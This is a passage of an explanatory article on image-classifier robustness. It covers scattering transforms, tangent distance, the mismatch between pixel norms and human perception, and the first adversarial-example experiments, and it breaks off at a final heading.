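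The transform next takes the magnitude of each response, which gives a map of where ripples of that kind are strong. It then averages the map over a window, so that small shifts have little effect. Without the magnitudes, the positive and negative parts of the responses would cancel in the average. Averaging loses the positions of the ripples within the window. To recover some of this information, the transform applies wavelets to the map, takes magnitudes again and averages those too. In principle it can keep repeating this, but three rounds captured about 99% or more of the energy (the sum of squares) in a collection of ordinary photographs.

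A scattering transform with suitable wavelets never increases the L2 distance between two pictures, so a small pixel change stays small. If a picture shifts by t pixels and the window is W pixels wide, the output changes by an amount at most proportional to t/W, so doubling the window halves the bound. But a wider window can also bring different pictures closer together, and it never moves them farther apart. The best width depends on the task. In Bruna and Mallat's tests, it was 8 pixels for handwritten digits and the full width of the picture for textures such as cloth or stone.

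They also ran a fairly clean comparison of representations. They gave the same type of classifier, a support vector machine that compares pictures only by their distances, three descriptions of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. These were its error rates:

| Training digits | Raw pixels | Fourier magnitudes in small windows | Scattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.2% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
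| 60,000 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.43% |

The gap in percentage points is much smaller with 60,000 examples, probably because a new digit then has a close match in nearly the same position, even when compared as raw pixels.

### Tangent distance

In *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* (1992), Simard, Le Cun and Denker still represented images as pixels but changed how to measure the distance between them. They wanted to recognize handwritten digits by finding the most similar stored example. In their opening illustration, a thick, slanted 9 is closer in ordinary L2 distance to a thick, slanted 4 than to a thin, upright 9.

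The ideal solution would compare every shifted, rotated or thickened version of one digit with every such version of the other and keep the smallest distance. Each digit's versions form a curved surface in pixel space, and finding the closest points of two curved surfaces is hard because a search can easily get stuck at a pair that is only locally the closest. Simard and colleagues therefore replaced each surface with a flat approximation, its tangent plane.

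For a digit P, they computed one tangent vector for each kind of change. The tangent vector for a horizontal shift, for instance, lists the rate at which each pixel value changes as the digit starts to move sideways. If the columns of a matrix L_P hold these vectors, then every point on the tangent plane has the form P + L_P a, where the list a says how much of each change to apply. The tangent distance between P and another digit E is the smallest value of

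‖(P + L_P a) − (E + L_E b)‖

over all choices of a and b. This is a least-squares problem, which a computer solves exactly with a small set of linear equations.

The simplest case uses a single tangent vector, for a sideways shift of P. Suppose P and E are 5 units apart, and the component of their difference along that tangent is 4 units. Sliding P along the tangent removes this component, leaving a distance of 3 by Pythagoras's theorem.

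Ignoring a direction can also hide real differences. The ramp described earlier brightens steadily from left to right. Shifting it sideways has the same effect as brightening it everywhere, so tangent distance would leave out the change in brightness along with the shift.

Simard and colleagues moved a 16 × 16 picture of a handwritten digit sideways, one pixel at a time. At each step they computed the L2 distance from the original and the tangent distance, using only the tangent vector for horizontal shifts in the latter. The L2 distance rose in proportion to the shift from the start, while the tangent distance stayed very small up to about two pixels and then rose. The curve was lopsided for large shifts because part of the digit had left the frame.

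A longer account, *Transformation Invariance in Pattern Recognition* by Simard, Le Cun and colleagues (1998), examines what matters for recognition, which is whether a shifted digit is still closer to its original than to other digits. It compares a shifted 3 with one example of each digit. When the shift exceeded two pixels, the nearest example by L2 distance was an 8 or a 5. The 3 was still the nearest by tangent distance after a shift of five pixels, almost a third of the picture's width.

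The main test in 1992 used 9,709 stored examples and 2,007 test digits, all from US mail envelopes. The tangent vectors represented seven changes: horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, scaling, two kinds of stretching and squeezing, and line thickness. Each test digit took the label of its nearest stored example.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Nearest example, L2 distance | 5.9% |
| The group's best neural network | 3.3% |
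| Nearest example, tangent distance | 2.6% |
| People | 2.5% |

Changing the distance eliminated more than half of the errors, with the same examples and the same rule. The human figure comes from two members of the research group and corresponds to about two fewer misclassified digits than tangent distance. Shifts account for only part of the improvement, since the error was 3.3% without the tangent vector for line thickness.

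The L2 distance was still useful as a first filter. Computing the tangent distance from each test digit to only its 100 nearest examples in L2 distance gave the same accuracy as computing it to every example, and was about a hundred times faster. So the right example was usually among the closest 1% in pixel space, but often wasn't the closest.

As with scattering, the advantage shrank as the training set grew. In the 1998 account, with 60,000 training digits from another collection, tangent distance had an error of 1.1%, matching a large neural network, and a combination of several networks reached 0.7%. According to that account, this is because a more sophisticated method can learn some of the invariances from enough examples.

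### How can tangent distance work if there are no tangents?

Simard and colleagues computed tangent planes for black ink on white paper. The previous section seems to rule this out, because the distance between a sharp-edged picture and its shifted copy grows with the square root of a small shift, so the surface of shifted copies has no tangent plane.

They could do so because they blurred the digits first. The 1992 tests used a Gaussian blur with a width of 0.75 pixels, which they had chosen by eye and which turned out to be nearly the best. After this blur, a sharp edge rises from 10% to 90% of its contrast over about two pixels, so a small shift changes each pixel only a little.

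A stored image has values only at whole-number positions, so it isn't obvious how to define its rate of change under a tiny shift. In their 1998 account, Simard and colleagues place a small Gaussian at each pixel, with its height set by the pixel's brightness, and add the Gaussians together. The sum is a smooth function defined at every point, and its slopes have an exact formula. The horizontal slope gives the tangent vector for a horizontal shift.

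The tangent plane is therefore specific to the blurred digit. Wakin and colleagues found that the plane turns as the blur narrows, so the sharp digit has no single correct tangent plane.

The width of the smoothing also controls how far a digit can move before the flat approximation breaks down. Simard and colleagues call smoothing the most important factor in making tangent distance work, and recommend using as much as possible without blurring away the features that identify a digit. When they smoothed too much, the open lower loop of a 5 closed up and the program classified the digit as a 6.

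### Smooth with respect to what?

A Lipschitz bound can be a strong guarantee for nearby pictures, but it guarantees almost nothing for distant ones. With the margin of 2 and the constant of 4, the answer is guaranteed within 0.5 units. A one-pixel shift moves a typical photograph about 28 units, and over that distance the bound would allow the margin to fall by 112. Guaranteeing the answer after the shift would require a constant below 2/28, or about 0.07.

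Even so, the shift may not change the answer. A function can be sensitive to small pixel changes without being sensitive to shifts, or the reverse. For example, a score equal to a million times a picture's average brightness is very steep, with a Lipschitz constant of about 2,600 under the L2 norm, but a cyclic shift doesn't change it. A score equal to the value of one particular pixel has a constant of only 1, yet a one-pixel shift can take it from 0 to 1 if an edge passes over that pixel.

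We could ask for smoothness under a distance other than pixel distance, one that puts shifted copies of an image close together. The distance between scattering coefficients works well for this. Suppose a classifier that takes these coefficients as input has a Lipschitz constant K. Two images are never further apart in scattering coefficients than in pixels, so the whole system has a Lipschitz constant of at most K in pixel space. It also inherits a bound on how much its output changes under small shifts and warps. K could still be large, because the scattering transform doesn't limit the steepness of the classifier that follows it.

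Tangent distance is good for choosing between stored examples of digits, but it doesn't work in the same way. Suppose a 6 is rotated in small steps until it becomes a 9. Each picture lies almost in the tangent plane of the one before, and halving the step size cuts each tangent distance to about an eighth. There are then twice as many steps, so the total falls to about a quarter, and it approaches zero as the steps get smaller. If a classifier's scores had a Lipschitz constant under tangent distance, their total change from the 6 to the 9 would also have to be zero, and the classifier couldn't tell the two digits apart.

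What if we let the classifier define the distance? For a classifier with scores f, define

d(x, y) = ‖f(x) − f(y)‖.

If we measure the distance between two images by the difference in the classifier's scores, those scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for any classifier, even one that assigns labels at random. If a faint change to a photograph turned "cat" into "dog", the two pictures would count as far apart because their scores differ. The classifier would still count as smooth, so we would learn nothing about it from the bound.

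Measuring distance with a network's own internal features can hide the same problem. In many networks, the scores are weighted sums of the features in the last hidden layer, so the final layer's weights alone limit how quickly the scores can change with those features. This is true even if the earlier layers turn an invisible pixel change into an enormous change in the features.

A claim that a model is smooth therefore needs a distance that can be justified independently of the model. The justification for tangent distance was knowledge of handwriting. People press harder or more lightly on a pen, and a thicker 3 is still a 3. Simard and colleagues point out that the same allowance for thickness would be meaningless for faces or speech. The usual justification for a pixel budget such as 8/255 is that people can't see the change, or at least that it doesn't affect what they recognize in the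 picture. This is a claim about human vision that experiments can test.

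## Do pixel distances match what people see?

A pixel budget can fail by excluding changes that people don't notice, such as a one-pixel shift, or by allowing changes that make a picture look different. Looking different can mean that people notice a change or that they see another object. People may notice faint grain over a photograph of a cat but still see a cat. Visible grain matters to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, but the classifier's original answer becomes wrong only if people stop seeing a cat.

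### Images that look alike but are far apart

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, describe 32 × 32 pixel pictures of a dog and a horse that were slightly rotated and shifted. People would hardly see a difference, but a classifier mistook the dog for a cat and the horse for a truck. The L2 distance between each altered picture and its original was at least 15.8, out of a possible 55.4. At least one value had changed by 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

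An attacker can also bend a picture instead of shifting all of it equally. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) moved each pixel by its own small amount, searching for displacements that would make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. Instead of a pixel norm, they penalized differences between neighbouring pixels' displacements, which keeps the bending smooth.

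They then showed 93 people an original photograph and its bent version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the bent version in 47% of 2,740 judgments, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell which was which. (Someone could notice a difference between the two and still not know which was the original, so this doesn't quite show that the changes were invisible.)

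Defences based on pixel norms worked much less well against bending. The usual defence was adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Against one network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten categories, attacks on pixel values succeeded 21% to 23% of the time, while bending succeeded 49% of the time.

### Images that are close but look different

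Sharif and colleagues also tested the opposite failure. They recruited 399 people online, 201 for a study of MNIST handwritten digits and 99 for each of two studies of CIFAR-10 pictures. (The total is given as 299 in the abstract of the workshop version.) Each person labelled 25 pictures from one of three sets: unaltered pictures, adversarial examples meant to fool only a classifier, and pictures altered by a similar amount but meant to fool people too.

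For the digits, the measure was the number of pixels changed, which researchers call the L0 norm. A member of the team edited digits by hand in a photo editor, changing about 4.5% of the pixels. For the CIFAR-10 pictures, a program searched for changes of a fixed L2 or L∞ size. These are the shares of correct labels that people gave:

| Pictures and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a classifier | Altered to fool people too |
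|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The result is clearest for digits. People were nearly as confident about the edited digits as about the originals, because a few well-placed pixels had turned one digit into another. With the CIFAR-10 pictures, their confidence dropped from above 4 on a five-point scale to about 3, so many of them were probably guessing what a spoiled picture showed.

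These budgets were large compared with 8/255. An L∞ norm of 0.1 is about 25 steps on the 256-step scale, and an L2 norm of 6 is about three and a half times the L2 norm of changing every value by 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller budgets might not fool people. But the rotated and shifted pictures were more than twice as far from their originals as the pictures that people got wrong 43% of the time.

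### When do people first notice a change?

Naming the object in a thumbnail is a crude test, since people can notice changes far too small to affect the name they give. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a viewer can detect. They also surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception. The rest gave no justification.

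Sen and colleagues showed participants a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and had them press an arrow key to strengthen a change to the image until they could just see it. The ten kinds of change included adversarial attacks, scattered dots and altered rectangles. The researchers kept the results of 42 of the 68 participants, after dropping those who failed any of four attention checks.

No pixel p-norm matches what people see. If one did, every kind of change to a given photograph would become noticeable at the same norm. A p-norm is calculated by raising the size of each change to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root (L2 is the case p = 2). If s values each change by a steps, the p-norm is a × s^(1/p), wherever those values are. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or grouped around the eyes. People noticed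 the scattered changes at a median of 62 steps and the changes around the eyes at 37, but the two thresholds would be equal if any p-norm matched perception.

In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used the same data to divide each measure's largest just-noticeable distance among the ten kinds of change by its smallest. A perfect measure would have a ratio of 1.

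| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 143 | 96 | 90 |
| 3-norm | 18 | 12 | 11 |
| L∞ norm | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| L2 distance between network features | 512 | 683 | 381 |
| Structural similarity | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |

None of the measures came close to 1. The 3-norm was the best for two of the three photographs. It was also the best overall in the 2019 analysis, which compared how much each measure varied across all the judgments. The 3-norm is a compromise between the L∞ norm, which ignores how many values change, and the L2 norm, which gives their number a lot of weight.

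The worst ratios come from comparing a change to one value with a change to the whole picture. In the panda photograph, people noticed a whole-picture change at about 9.5 steps per value and a change to a single value at about 35 steps. The 35-step figure excludes about half of the single-value trials, in which people never saw the change.

In the same experiment, people noticed one standard adversarial attack on the panda photograph at only 4 steps, so a budget of 8/255 allows visible changes. It would also exclude an attack that people didn't notice. When a small central rectangle in the cat photograph was changed by 20 steps, a classifier's output switched to "lynx", but people didn't notice the change until it reached 35 steps.

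The study used a small sample of three photographs, and participants could look back at the original, which viewers outside the study often can't do. None of the ten changes moved anything sideways, so the results don't show which measure handles shifts best.

### Pictures whose correct label changes

A model can also be too insensitive to changes in its input. For *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that can run backwards, from its outputs to a picture. It has as many outputs as inputs, but uses only 1,000 of them as class scores. They combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining outputs of another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same class scores as the first. They also found such pictures for an ordinary network by searching.

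Those pictures could be any distance apart. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues looked for the same failure inside a norm ball, the set of all pictures within a given distance of an original. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues extended the work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020).

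To turn an 8 into another digit, for example, a program by Tramèr and colleagues slightly shifted and rotated training digits of other classes to find the one closest to the 8. It then altered the 8 to look more like that digit while staying within the allowed pixel distance. One of the researchers also made 50 examples by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of people agreed on a new one.

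| Budget | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ norm of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ norm of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

When the program instead minimized the number of changed pixels, it changed 55% of the labels, altering an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels when it succeeded.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of MNIST test digits, no change with an L∞ norm of up to 0.4 could move its prediction away from the original label. On the 100 digits that the program altered within that limit, the classifier's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits, they matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but some of the changes it covered had made the original label wrong.

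A classifier with no defence did better on these pictures. It gave the new label for 33% of the digits whose label had changed within a budget of 0.3, while a classifier adversarially trained with that budget never did.

### Why not make the ball bigger?

For a given picture, Tramèr and colleagues define ε* as the size of the smallest change that would make people label it differently. If a model gives the same answer throughout a ball around the picture with a radius larger than ε*, it must be wrong about at least one picture in the ball. This is true of any such model, so more training data or a better network can't fix it.

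A smaller ball can leave out pictures that look the same as the original, and the model can still misclassify those. Suppose a picture with a different correct label is 3 units from the original and a shifted copy of the original is 5 units away. Any ball large enough to include the shifted copy also includes the other picture, so requiring the same label throughout the ball would make the model mislabel that picture. A radius below 3 excludes the other picture but doesn't constrain the model's answer for the shifted copy.

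Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an L2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry, at a distance of 22. Shifting a typical 224 × 224 photograph by one pixel produces an L2 distance of about 28. An L2 ball around a photograph that is large enough to include the shifted copy could therefore also include a version with a different main object.

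In the L∞ norm, a plain grey picture with every value at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible picture. As calculated earlier, the ball around an ordinary photograph may need a radius of 0.6 to include a copy shifted by one pixel. A ball that size around any photograph also contains the grey picture, so a classifier that gave one answer throughout each ball would have to give every photograph the same label.

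Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust but useless. They also describe a less extreme case, in which a program turns every pixel with a value above 0.5 white and every other pixel black before classifying a digit. This removes most small pixel changes, but it can also make a 4 with some faint strokes identical to a 1.

Excessive robustness can be hard to detect with ordinary tests. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, so the test set contains few of the ambiguous pictures on which such a model fails. The model can also rely on shortcuts. Tramèr and colleagues found that the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, although that number has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits made models agree with people more often, but those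 trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than an undefended model.

### Other ways to measure the change

If no radius works, perhaps a different distance would. Researchers have tried several.

**Colour distance.** *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) uses CIEDE2000, a colour-difference formula fitted to large studies of human vision. On a bright green square, noise in the green channel is visible, but identical noise in the blue channel is not. Minimizing CIEDE2000 distance instead of the L2 norm raised the average L2 size of the adversarial changes from 0.92 to 1.22, but reduced the perceived colour difference by about 40%. The formula improves the comparison of one pixel with another, but it still compares values at the same position, so a shifted edge counts as a large change.

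**Wasserstein distance.** This distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, treats brightness as a pile of sand and measures the least work needed to rearrange one picture into another. Moving a white line by two pixels costs twice as much as moving it by one. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, shifted MNIST digits by 5%, 10% and 20% of the picture's width. The average Wasserstein distance rose roughly in proportion, from 1.0 to 2.2 to 4.2, while the L2 distance went from 5.2 to 8.1 to 10.3. (Sen and colleagues compared pictures as one-dimensional histograms, so their poor result for the earth mover's distance may not apply to this two-dimensional version.)

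An earlier version of the method rescaled all pictures to the same total brightness before comparing them. Hu and colleagues exploited this by making digits 30 times dimmer, which added nothing to the Wasserstein distance and made a supposedly robust classifier misread 86% of them. They then required the total brightness to stay the same, but that rule forbids even a slight brightening of the whole picture.

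Training against Wasserstein attacks did not improve accuracy on shifted digits. When digits moved by 10% of the width, an ordinary model was right 85.8% of the time and the trained model 82.3%. The training did help with mildly blurred CIFAR-10 pictures, raising accuracy from 35% to 70%. Hu and colleagues think the attack budget they could defend against was too small to cover real shifts. They add that a Wasserstein ball allows many strange rearrangements besides shifts, which makes it hard to defend.

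The **structural similarity** index compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and a score of 1 means that two pictures are identical. Sharif and colleagues found that it can give low scores to pictures that look alike and high scores to pictures that look different. The slightly rotated and shifted horse scored only 0.36 against its original. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, while one of them scored 0.77 against a noisy copy of itself. A portrait with another actor's face swapped in scored 0.95.

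In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) used a distance called LPIPS, which takes a network's internal features for two pictures from several layers, rescales them and computes the L2 distance between them. In an online study, LPIPS correlated well with people's judgments of how visible they found seven types of adversarial change. Sen and colleagues had found that distances between network features matched people's judgments poorly, but they used only the last hidden layer.

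Adversarial training with a limit on LPIPS distance also protected against kinds of changes that the model hadn't seen in training. Laidlaw and colleagues tested models on 100 ImageNet classes, counting an answer as correct only if it stayed correct under each of five attacks, including bending and recolouring. The LPIPS-trained model scored 32.5%, compared with 12.3% after L2 training and 0.5% after L∞ training.

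Feature distances can also fail, because the network supplying the features can have adversarial examples of its own. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested feature distances against human judgments about which of two pictures is more similar to a third. Distances based on DINO, a network that learned from pictures without labels, agreed with people 90.2% of the time. After an attacker changed the third picture by at most 4/255 per value, agreement fell to 1.1%. For a version of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, agreement fell from 85.1% to zero.

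Croce and colleagues then retrained the networks so that their features stayed nearly the same under any pixel change of up to 4/255. Agreement under attack rose to about 72% for both networks. Agreement on unaltered pictures also rose, slightly for DINO (to 90.9%) and more for CLIP (to 91.1%). So a pixel norm helped produce a distance that matches human vision better, even though the norm itself matches it poorly.

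A perfect distance may be unattainable. Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance that always puts two pictures with the same correct label closer together than two with different labels. With this distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify every picture correctly by finding the nearest example. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the recognition task.

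### The case for pixel norms

Jacobsen and colleagues showed in 2019 how pixel norms fail, but still called robustness to norm-bounded changes "a useful benchmark task". A norm takes one line of code to compute and gives everyone the same number, while human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. Norms also make proofs possible, including proofs of safe distances based on Lipschitz constants.

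The best argument for using pixel distances is that robustness within a small ball is a minimum requirement. If no change within the budget can alter the correct label, then a model that changes a correct answer inside the ball has made a mistake, whichever distance best describes human vision. The ball doesn't need to include every image that looks the same.

This argument depends on the size of the budget. For MNIST, 0.3 is too large. For colour pictures, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier findings that a change of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and that 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. A budget of 8/255 is half the smaller change. It is easier to argue that this budget preserves what a picture shows than that people can't see the change, because people noticed an attack on the panda at 4/255.

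Tramèr and colleagues also object that, in their digit experiments, even models trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended model on label-changing pictures from outside those budgets. Training the models to keep their predictions constant within a small ball had made them too insensitive to changes beyond it. Croce and colleagues' results point the other way, since retraining made their networks' distances more like human judgments. The tasks were very different, so it isn't clear how far either result generalizes.

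Shifts still need a separate test, with a budget that limits how far the picture moves instead of how much its pixel values change.

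## What did the first adversarial examples show about smooth predictions?

The smoothness assumption is that a small enough change to a training picture won't change a classifier's answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that named adversarial examples. For every picture they tried, they found a change that was too faint to see but produced a wrong answer. They described the networks as "discontinuous" and suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" of pixel space, but neither description fits the evidence well.

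### Near and far from the training examples

Researchers had argued that a deep network's many layers help it label pictures that are far from any training example. Szegedy and colleagues mention views of one object from different angles, which can be far apart in pixel space and still share a label.

The first adversarial examples tested how networks label pictures very close to a training example. The arguments about distant pictures had assumed that a network would label these nearby pictures correctly. Many kernel methods, which label a picture by its similarity to stored examples, rely on the same assumption. It seemed safe for images because an imperceptible change doesn't normally turn one object into another.

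### Searching for the nearest wrong answer

For a picture x and a chosen wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change r that would produce that label:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here f gives the network's label, and the limits on the values ensure that the result is still a valid picture. This problem is hard to solve directly. The label stays constant until the picture crosses the decision boundary, so it gives a search no slope to follow. They therefore used the loss, which falls gradually as the network assigns more probability to l, and minimized

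c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l).

The number c sets how heavily the search penalizes distance from the original picture. If c is too high, the picture hardly changes and keeps its label, and if it is too low, the search reaches l but changes the picture more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues tried different values of c to find a small change that still produced the label l. For each value they ran L-BFGS, an algorithm that chooses its steps using gradients and an estimate of the curvature. They changed only the pixel values and kept the network's weights fixed.

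This method can miss the nearest picture with label l. The distances it finds are therefore upper limits, and even smaller changes might work.

### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues attacked several MNIST digit classifiers and AlexNet, a convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They also attacked a car detector that used a network trained on about ten million unlabeled YouTube images.

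They measured each change by its L2 norm divided by √D, the typical change per pixel. For MNIST, where D is 784, they reported these averages (the L2 column multiplies them by 28):

| MNIST classifier | Ordinary test error | Typical change per pixel | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
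| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Classifier on features learned without labels | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

A change of 0.06 is about 15 steps on the 256-step scale. In the later tests by Hu and colleagues, shifting MNIST digits by 5% of the image's width moved them 5.2 units, about three times as far as most of these attacks did.

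The changes to photographs were much fainter. For 64 pictures given to AlexNet, the average distortion was 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit colour value. On a 224 × 224 colour picture, that would be an L2 distance of about 2.5, one-eleventh of the estimated 28 for a one-pixel shift.

The changes in the table reduced the classifiers' accuracy on their training digits to zero. The two networks with hidden layers had classified all of those digits correctly beforehand. The smoothness assumption therefore failed around the examples the networks had learned from.

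Random noise was far less effective than the attack. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white, which made the digits hardly readable. The classifier still got 51% of them right, while guessing would give about 10%. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the network with layers of 100 units made no errors, although the attack had fooled it every time with a typical change of 0.058.

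Noise of that strength typically moves a picture only 0.1 units in any one direction, compared with the attack's 1.6.

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that adding random noise to pictures during training also had little effect on how many pictures an attacker could alter successfully. Very strong noise may have removed some of the smallest attacks, but accuracy fell significantly.

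Szegedy and colleagues had more success using adversarial examples as training data. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced part of it and mixed it into the training set. Trained this way, a network with two layers of 100 units had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using a penalty on large weights and about 1.3% using dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The tests used ordinary digits, so they didn't measure whether the network had become harder to fool.

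### The same examples on other networks

Adversarial examples might have been accidents of a particular training run. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained three networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half but had layers of different sizes. Network C had the same design as A and learned from the second half. They then altered the test digits to fool A and gave the results to all three:

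| Change to the test digits | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Random noise, 0.06 per pixel | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Smallest change found that fools A, about 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, 0.1 per pixel | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| The same change for A, lengthened to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |

Adversarial examples transfer when they also fool other networks. The effect on C was weak at first, at 5.9% compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size, but it became much stronger when the change was larger.

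The lengthened changes probably worked better because the search finds a picture just past network A's boundary, and network C's boundary may be slightly further away in the same direction. If so, the networks share many of the directions in which a small change causes a wrong answer, even though they have no training examples in common.

The networks were small and had no convolutional layers, and both halves of the data came from the same collection of digits. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute adversarial examples to a few unusual training images. It also means an attacker may not need access to the network they want to fool.

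### A parallel discovery in computer security

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) independently developed similar attacks in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They were studying malware detectors, which criminals have a reason to fool. Biggio and Roli (2017), in their history *Wild Patterns*, trace attacks of this general kind to work in 2004 on linear spam filters, which people could trick by changing a few words in an email.

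According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues originally wanted to find out which features of a picture a network relied on, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter its classification. They expected to see changes to the object or the background, and were surprised to find almost nothing visible.

Biggio and colleagues set a fixed limit on how much the attacker could change an input, then used gradient descent to lower the "malicious" score as far as possible within that limit, rather than looking for the smallest change that would evade the detector. Adjusting the detector's threshold easily stops an example that only just crosses the boundary, so an attacker would want to go well past the boundary.

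"Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" demonstrated its method by changing a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labeled it a 7, then tested the method on PDF files containing malware. The detectors counted keywords in each file's structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Adding five to ten was almost always enough to get past a linear detector. When the attacker couldn't see the detector, attacks built using a substitute trained on just 100 files worked nearly as well, which is another case of transfer.

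Neural networks seemed much harder to fool at first. Their scores were almost flat around many of the malicious files, so the gradient gave the search no useful direction. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, and the attack succeeded much more often. A classifier can therefore look robust because its score is flat near an example and the search gets stuck.

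### Bounding the steepness of AlexNet

Szegedy and colleagues also asked how steeply a network's output could change with its input. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a ReLU. The constants don't affect the distance between two points, and the ReLU never increases it. The layer's Lipschitz constant under the L2 norm is therefore at most the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

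For a convolutional layer, they calculated this factor with the Fourier transform. Convolution acts on each frequency separately (apart from some mixing when the stride is greater than one), so they could look for the frequency that the layer amplifies most.

The upper bounds for AlexNet's five convolutional layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11. For its three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, they were 3.12, 4 and 4. Multiplying all eight gives about 790,000. Another version of the paper lists 20 for the first layer and 7.3 for the fourth, which raises the product to about 5.6 million. The product leaves out AlexNet's pooling steps, which combine neighbouring values, and the normalization steps in its original design. Both could contribute further factors.

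A small bound would have ruled out adversarial examples. Suppose the bound for the whole network were 1 and the correct class led by 10. The gap between two scores can change by at most √2 times as much as the whole list of scores, so any change to the picture that altered the answer would need an L2 norm of at least 10/√2 ≈ 7. With a bound of 790,000, the guaranteed distance shrinks to about 0.000009. Changing one pixel value by one step moves a picture 0.004 units, so the guarantee covers no other picture that an ordinary image file can store.

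A large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist. For example, one layer might stretch one direction by 1,000 and shrink another by 1,000, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 1,000, so the bound is their product, a million, but together the layers leave every input unchanged and the true constant is 1. Even if the true constant is large, the steep part may be far from any photograph, or the scores may all rise together without changing their order.

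Later work showed how loose the product can be. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018), who credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first bound of this kind, proved that calculating the exact constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so no efficient method can work for every network unless P = NP. For networks with only two inputs, they could search a fine grid for the steepest slope. In a ten-layer network, the steepest slope they found was 17.1, while the product was 19,248.

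In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) studied the convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet. The product of the layer bounds was about 2,510, while the steepest slope they computed at any of 500 ImageNet photographs was 1.44. The true maximum could be higher, since they checked only those points.

The product is still popular because it is easy to compute. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most widely used bound for large networks, though it is sometimes "overly conservative". Researchers have since designed networks whose bounds are small enough to give useful guarantees.

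### Discontinuous, or just steep?

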